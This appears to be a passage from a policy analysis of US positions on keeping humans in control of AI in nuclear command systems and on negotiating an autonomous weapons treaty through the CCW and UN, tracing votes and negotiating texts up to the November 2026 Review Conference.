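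In a national report to the NPT conference in May 2026, the Trump administration promised to retain a human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The report drops the earlier wording "all actions critical to". This could make the promise stricter, since it is no longer limited to critical actions, or looser, since one person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming the existing policy, and nothing suggests that the administration intended a change.

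The conference ended without an agreed outcome, as the two before it had, so these national promises did not become a shared one. The US delegation said it had proposed talks among several countries on "transparency, risk reduction, and nuclear testing", an offer Kimball considered vague. The delegation didn't list AI, though risk reduction could include it.

The Pentagon has not published a successor to the 2022 review either. It chose to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal Nuclear Posture Review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). Meanwhile, the military is using more AI. Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. This use is compatible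 with the American promise as long as people review whatever is critical to a nuclear decision.

In a December 2025 resolution, the United Nations General Assembly asked for more detail than any US statement contains. It urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies keeping AI in nuclear command systems under human control and oversight. According to the text that Kimball quotes, such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly also wanted the policies to put this principle into practice. The United States has published the principle, but its public promises don't explain how the military applies it.

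### Whether the human really decides

People can be in the loop and approve every step of a decision, yet have little say in it if machines supply most of the judgment. Suppose an AI system combines radar and satellite data and reports that an attack is very likely under way. The duty officer has a few minutes and no independent way to check the estimate, so the officer passes it on. The President then picks from a list of responses that another program has ranked.

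For this reason, Kimball calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but "clearly insufficient." He worries about automation bias, particularly when leaders are under stress, and about algorithms that offer a President a menu of nuclear and non-nuclear responses. He also quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who warned that using AI to assemble a picture of a conflict "may create false confidence" in the information leaders receive. This objection also applies to the board's advice, because the board wanted AI to gather and combine information for a human to act on.

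People can also trust a system too little. An officer who has seen several false alarms, for example, might dismiss a correct warning. The European Leadership Network (2025) points out that too much or too little trust could distort a decision even if the AI works properly.

In a fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote, US officials argued that AI would give leaders better information faster, which "could help avoid unintended escalation". For example, a program might prevent a false alarm by spotting a faulty sensor that human analysts would have missed. The U.S. Department of Defense also maintained in 2022 that the President would have time to deliberate fully in the most plausible scenarios. The United States can launch while an attack is under way, but it has built its forces to survive a first strike so that it doesn't have to.

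This is a good reply for a crisis that develops over days, when the President can ask for a second opinion or wait for more evidence. It is much less reassuring if a large attack seems to be minutes away. In that case, faster analysis helps only if people use the time it saves to check the result. The promise to keep a human involved in informing the President is useful here, but a reviewer who sees only the AI system's conclusion can do little more than repeat it.

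The European Leadership Network has proposed a more demanding minimum, under which leaders should know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and keep the authority and time to disregard it. Militaries could test some of this in exercises by giving officers a false assessment and seeing how often they reject it. Su and colleagues also want states to specify how much human control they require and to limit which nuclear systems may use AI.

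Kimball would go further and restrict the technology itself. He wants governments to keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority. This would prevent a machine from starting a war on its own, but it wouldn't help a President who believed a false warning. He also wants a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, including new ones during a war. The US promise doesn't forbid this, as long as a person approves the result.

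## Why does the United States oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons?

American diplomats have opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons through three administrations. Their main argument is that the law of war already covers these weapons. They have also resisted the phrase "human control" for conventional weapons, though they have promised such control over nuclear ones.

### The legal argument

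The United States holds that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that can't be used within its rules, and that a treaty that went further would forbid lawful weapons. The law requires attackers to distinguish between military targets and civilians, and to hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. These duties apply to people, whatever weapon they use, so a commander who sends an autonomous drone into a crowded market is as responsible for the result as one who shells it.

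When the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) began work in 2017, the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) called the law of war "a robust and coherent system of regulation." *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) added that what the law requires often depends on how militaries use a weapon. American officials wanted the GGE to clarify the existing rules by studying how armed forces already used autonomous functions.

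The United States also has practical objections. In March 2023 a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument, since states still disagreed about basic questions. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the United States argued that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians, and that nobody has established that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate.

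The premise that existing law applies isn't controversial, and the GGE agreed on it years ago. But states may still need new law, because governments often add specific rules to general ones. The CCW exists for this purpose. One of its five protocols, a 1995 agreement that the United States joined, bans lasers designed to blind people. The general law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but a specific ban saved states from arguing about each new laser.

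The American case therefore depends on the further claim that autonomous weapons don't need rules of their own. The point about indiscriminate weapons is a good reply to calls to ban all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one to the two-part approach that, according to Bruun and colleagues, has gained support in the GGE. That approach would prohibit the autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and limit the rest. The point also doesn't answer people who think a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

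### Human judgment or human control?

The American standard comes from Pentagon Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each target. But it does set some limits. For example, a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator for further input.

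The directive's sentence on judgment names only commanders and operators, but the board's paraphrase adds "senior civilian policymakers". This is misleading because someone who reads only the paraphrase might think the directive requires civilian leaders to exercise judgment over individual attacks. Under the directive, senior officials separately review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. One of these reviewers, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is a military officer.

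The board defended the American wording with the example of precision-guided munitions, which nobody supervises all the way to impact once they are fired. If the law required human control over every weapon, a critic could argue that these common munitions were illegal. That would be a perverse result, since guidance usually makes a bomb more accurate.

The example is a problem only if "control" means continuous supervision, and many treaty supporters define it more broadly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed limits on the types of target and on how long, how widely and at what scale a weapon may operate. Under this approach, the crew controls the munition by choosing the target, knowing how the weapon behaves and deciding when to fire. The board's worry had some basis, since Bruun and colleagues think the demand for "meaningful human control" implies constant,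 analytical decision-making by a person. But they also report that by 2025 most states in the GGE agreed that the necessary level of control depends on the context.

A harder case is a munition that searches an area for several hours and attacks anything its software classifies as a tank. The commander chooses the area and the type of target but doesn't know which vehicle the munition will hit or who will be near it. Under the American standard, each government decides whether the commander has exercised enough judgment. A treaty could instead set a maximum search time or forbid such weapons in towns.

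Much of the dispute is about who sets the limits. Russia's position suggests that a government can accept the need for human control and still reject a treaty. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate called human control important for complying with the law, but argued that states should decide for themselves what form it takes and that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

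The United States has accepted the word "control" in some settings. In October 2022 it joined about 70 countries in a statement on the need for people to exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*. American officials seem to have objected mainly to control as a legal standard, and less to the word itself when it appeared with "appropriate" and "judgment".

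### The board's plan for the UN talks

In its 2023 report, the board advised the State Department to keep its position on the wording. It also wanted diplomats to persuade more states to support the Joint Proposal, a set of draft articles that the United States had submitted to the GGE that year with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The articles would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with humanitarian law, such as ones designed to attack civilians. Militaries using other autonomous weapons would have to be able to anticipate and control the effects of an attack. The articles also included measures on testing, training and accountability. Most of this restated existing law, which suited the American argument.

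The proposal stayed in circulation. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a paper titled *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*. But a different text, which the GGE's Dutch chair had drafted from many states' proposals, gained more support. In September 2025, 42 countries declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text. They included France, Germany and Norway, but none of the Joint Proposal's seven sponsors. By September 2026 the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

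The board also thought treaty supporters might leave the CCW, perhaps under Austria's leadership, and advised the Department to prepare for this, with the Political Declaration as a fallback text. This was good advice, because the CCW's consensus rule lets a single country block a treaty that every other member wants. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among the states that opposed a ban at the 2021 review conference. These countries can block a ban as long as the talks stay in the CCW, which gives treaty supporters a reason to leave.

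Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW, without the major military powers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, or they could move to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. Stop Killer Robots (2026) notes that under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties, currently 65, can have the UN Secretary-General convene a negotiating conference. Supporters could start negotiations this way, but opponents would probably still claim a veto over the resulting protocol.

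The board's later study of multilateral disarmament bodies produced no known advice on autonomous weapons, although the CCW's consensus rule would have been an obvious subject for it.

### How the American vote changed

Austria's first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in a UN General Assembly committee on 1 November 2023, the day after the board's vote, and the full Assembly adopted it that December. Austria and its co-sponsors have brought a resolution every year since.

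| Year | In favor | Against | Abstentions | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | In favor |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | In favor |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| 2026 (committee stage) | 163 | – | – | Unconfirmed |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the full Assembly. The 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. An American vote in favor that year would be surprising, given what US diplomats were arguing in Geneva at about the same time.

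The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 one arranged two days of consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The 2025 resolution arranged no new meeting, but it called on the CCW's members to complete the GGE's work "with a view to future negotiations". The Biden administration had also opposed negotiating a binding instrument, so it might have disliked that wording too.

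Still, the change of administration is probably the main reason for the switch. Bruun and colleagues list it first, along with geopolitical tension and objections to the text. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare 2025) reported that the same autumn, besides opposing the general resolution on military AI, the United States voted against one on AI in nuclear command systems. A problem with one sentence about autonomous weapons wouldn't explain all three votes. The United States opposed a treaty before the second Trump administration, but under Biden it was willing to support UN discussion of the subject as long as that didn't commit anyone to a treaty.

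### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, so the United States did not block it. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument" but leaves open whether the instrument would be binding.

For years the United States had thought a description of a lethal autonomous weapon unnecessary, but the experts finally agreed on one. It covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. Most states wanted to drop the word "lethal" because they feared it would leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on keeping it.

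According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A system apparently falls outside the description if the people planning an attack have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. It falls inside if they give it only a category of targets and it selects which objects to attack. A guided munition that a crew fires at a chosen target would then be outside, which seems to settle the board's example through the definition without giving up the word "control".

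EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls another part of the description surprisingly broad. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) covered only a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components. The final text requires only that they operate together. A distant sensor that sometimes supplies data to a weapon might therefore count as part of that weapon and need a legal review. The chair thought the two versions meant the same thing.

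The wording on human control also changed. In 2025 most states supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that humanitarian law already implicitly requires such control and judgment, while the United States called it useful guidance that the law doesn't require. In the 2026 report the phrase became "control and human judgment", as quoted by Türkiye's delegate. "Human" now describes only judgment, which is closer to the Pentagon's standard, though it isn't clear who asked for the change. Türkiye also said for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

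The American side was happier with the result than its critics were. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, but it still wanted negotiations based on the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly argued that the report didn't show all the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

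### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations. The United States proposed that the GGE spend five more years developing a non-binding instrument.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place in private, so his account may be one-sided. He reports that early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the main parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Supporters then gave up the word "protocol" in stages. At about two on Saturday morning the proposal was to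 "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called this a two-year extension of discussions, while a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, described a pledge to develop new rules in that time. The mandate's wording fits the Reuters description slightly better, because "elaborate" means drafting something. UN members used the same verb when they set up the committee that wrote the 2024 cybercrime convention. But 2028 is only a target, and members would not break any promise if they failed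 to agree by then. The mandate also doesn't settle what the instrument must contain or whether it will be binding.

Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, which around 100 countries supported, according to Reuters. The known objections to specific wording in the final hours came from Russia. Løvold blames Russia and the United States for weakening earlier drafts. There is less detail about what Israel did beyond opposing a binding outcome. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, but this is only partly true of the United States, which asked for five years and a non-binding instrument and got two years with the legal status left open. The US veto matters more than either point, because this process cannot produce a binding protocol unless the United States accepts it.

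The conference's procedural problems also showed the risk of requiring consensus. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that Russia had blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The members never formally adopted an agenda and worked informally all week. Rauf thought the results of the next two years would determine whether treaty supporters leave the CCW.

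If they do leave, a new treaty could affect American forces even if the United States did not join. France, Germany and Norway have said they are ready to negotiate. If they accepted limits on autonomous weapons, the United States might have to respect those limits when operating from their territory or fighting alongside them.
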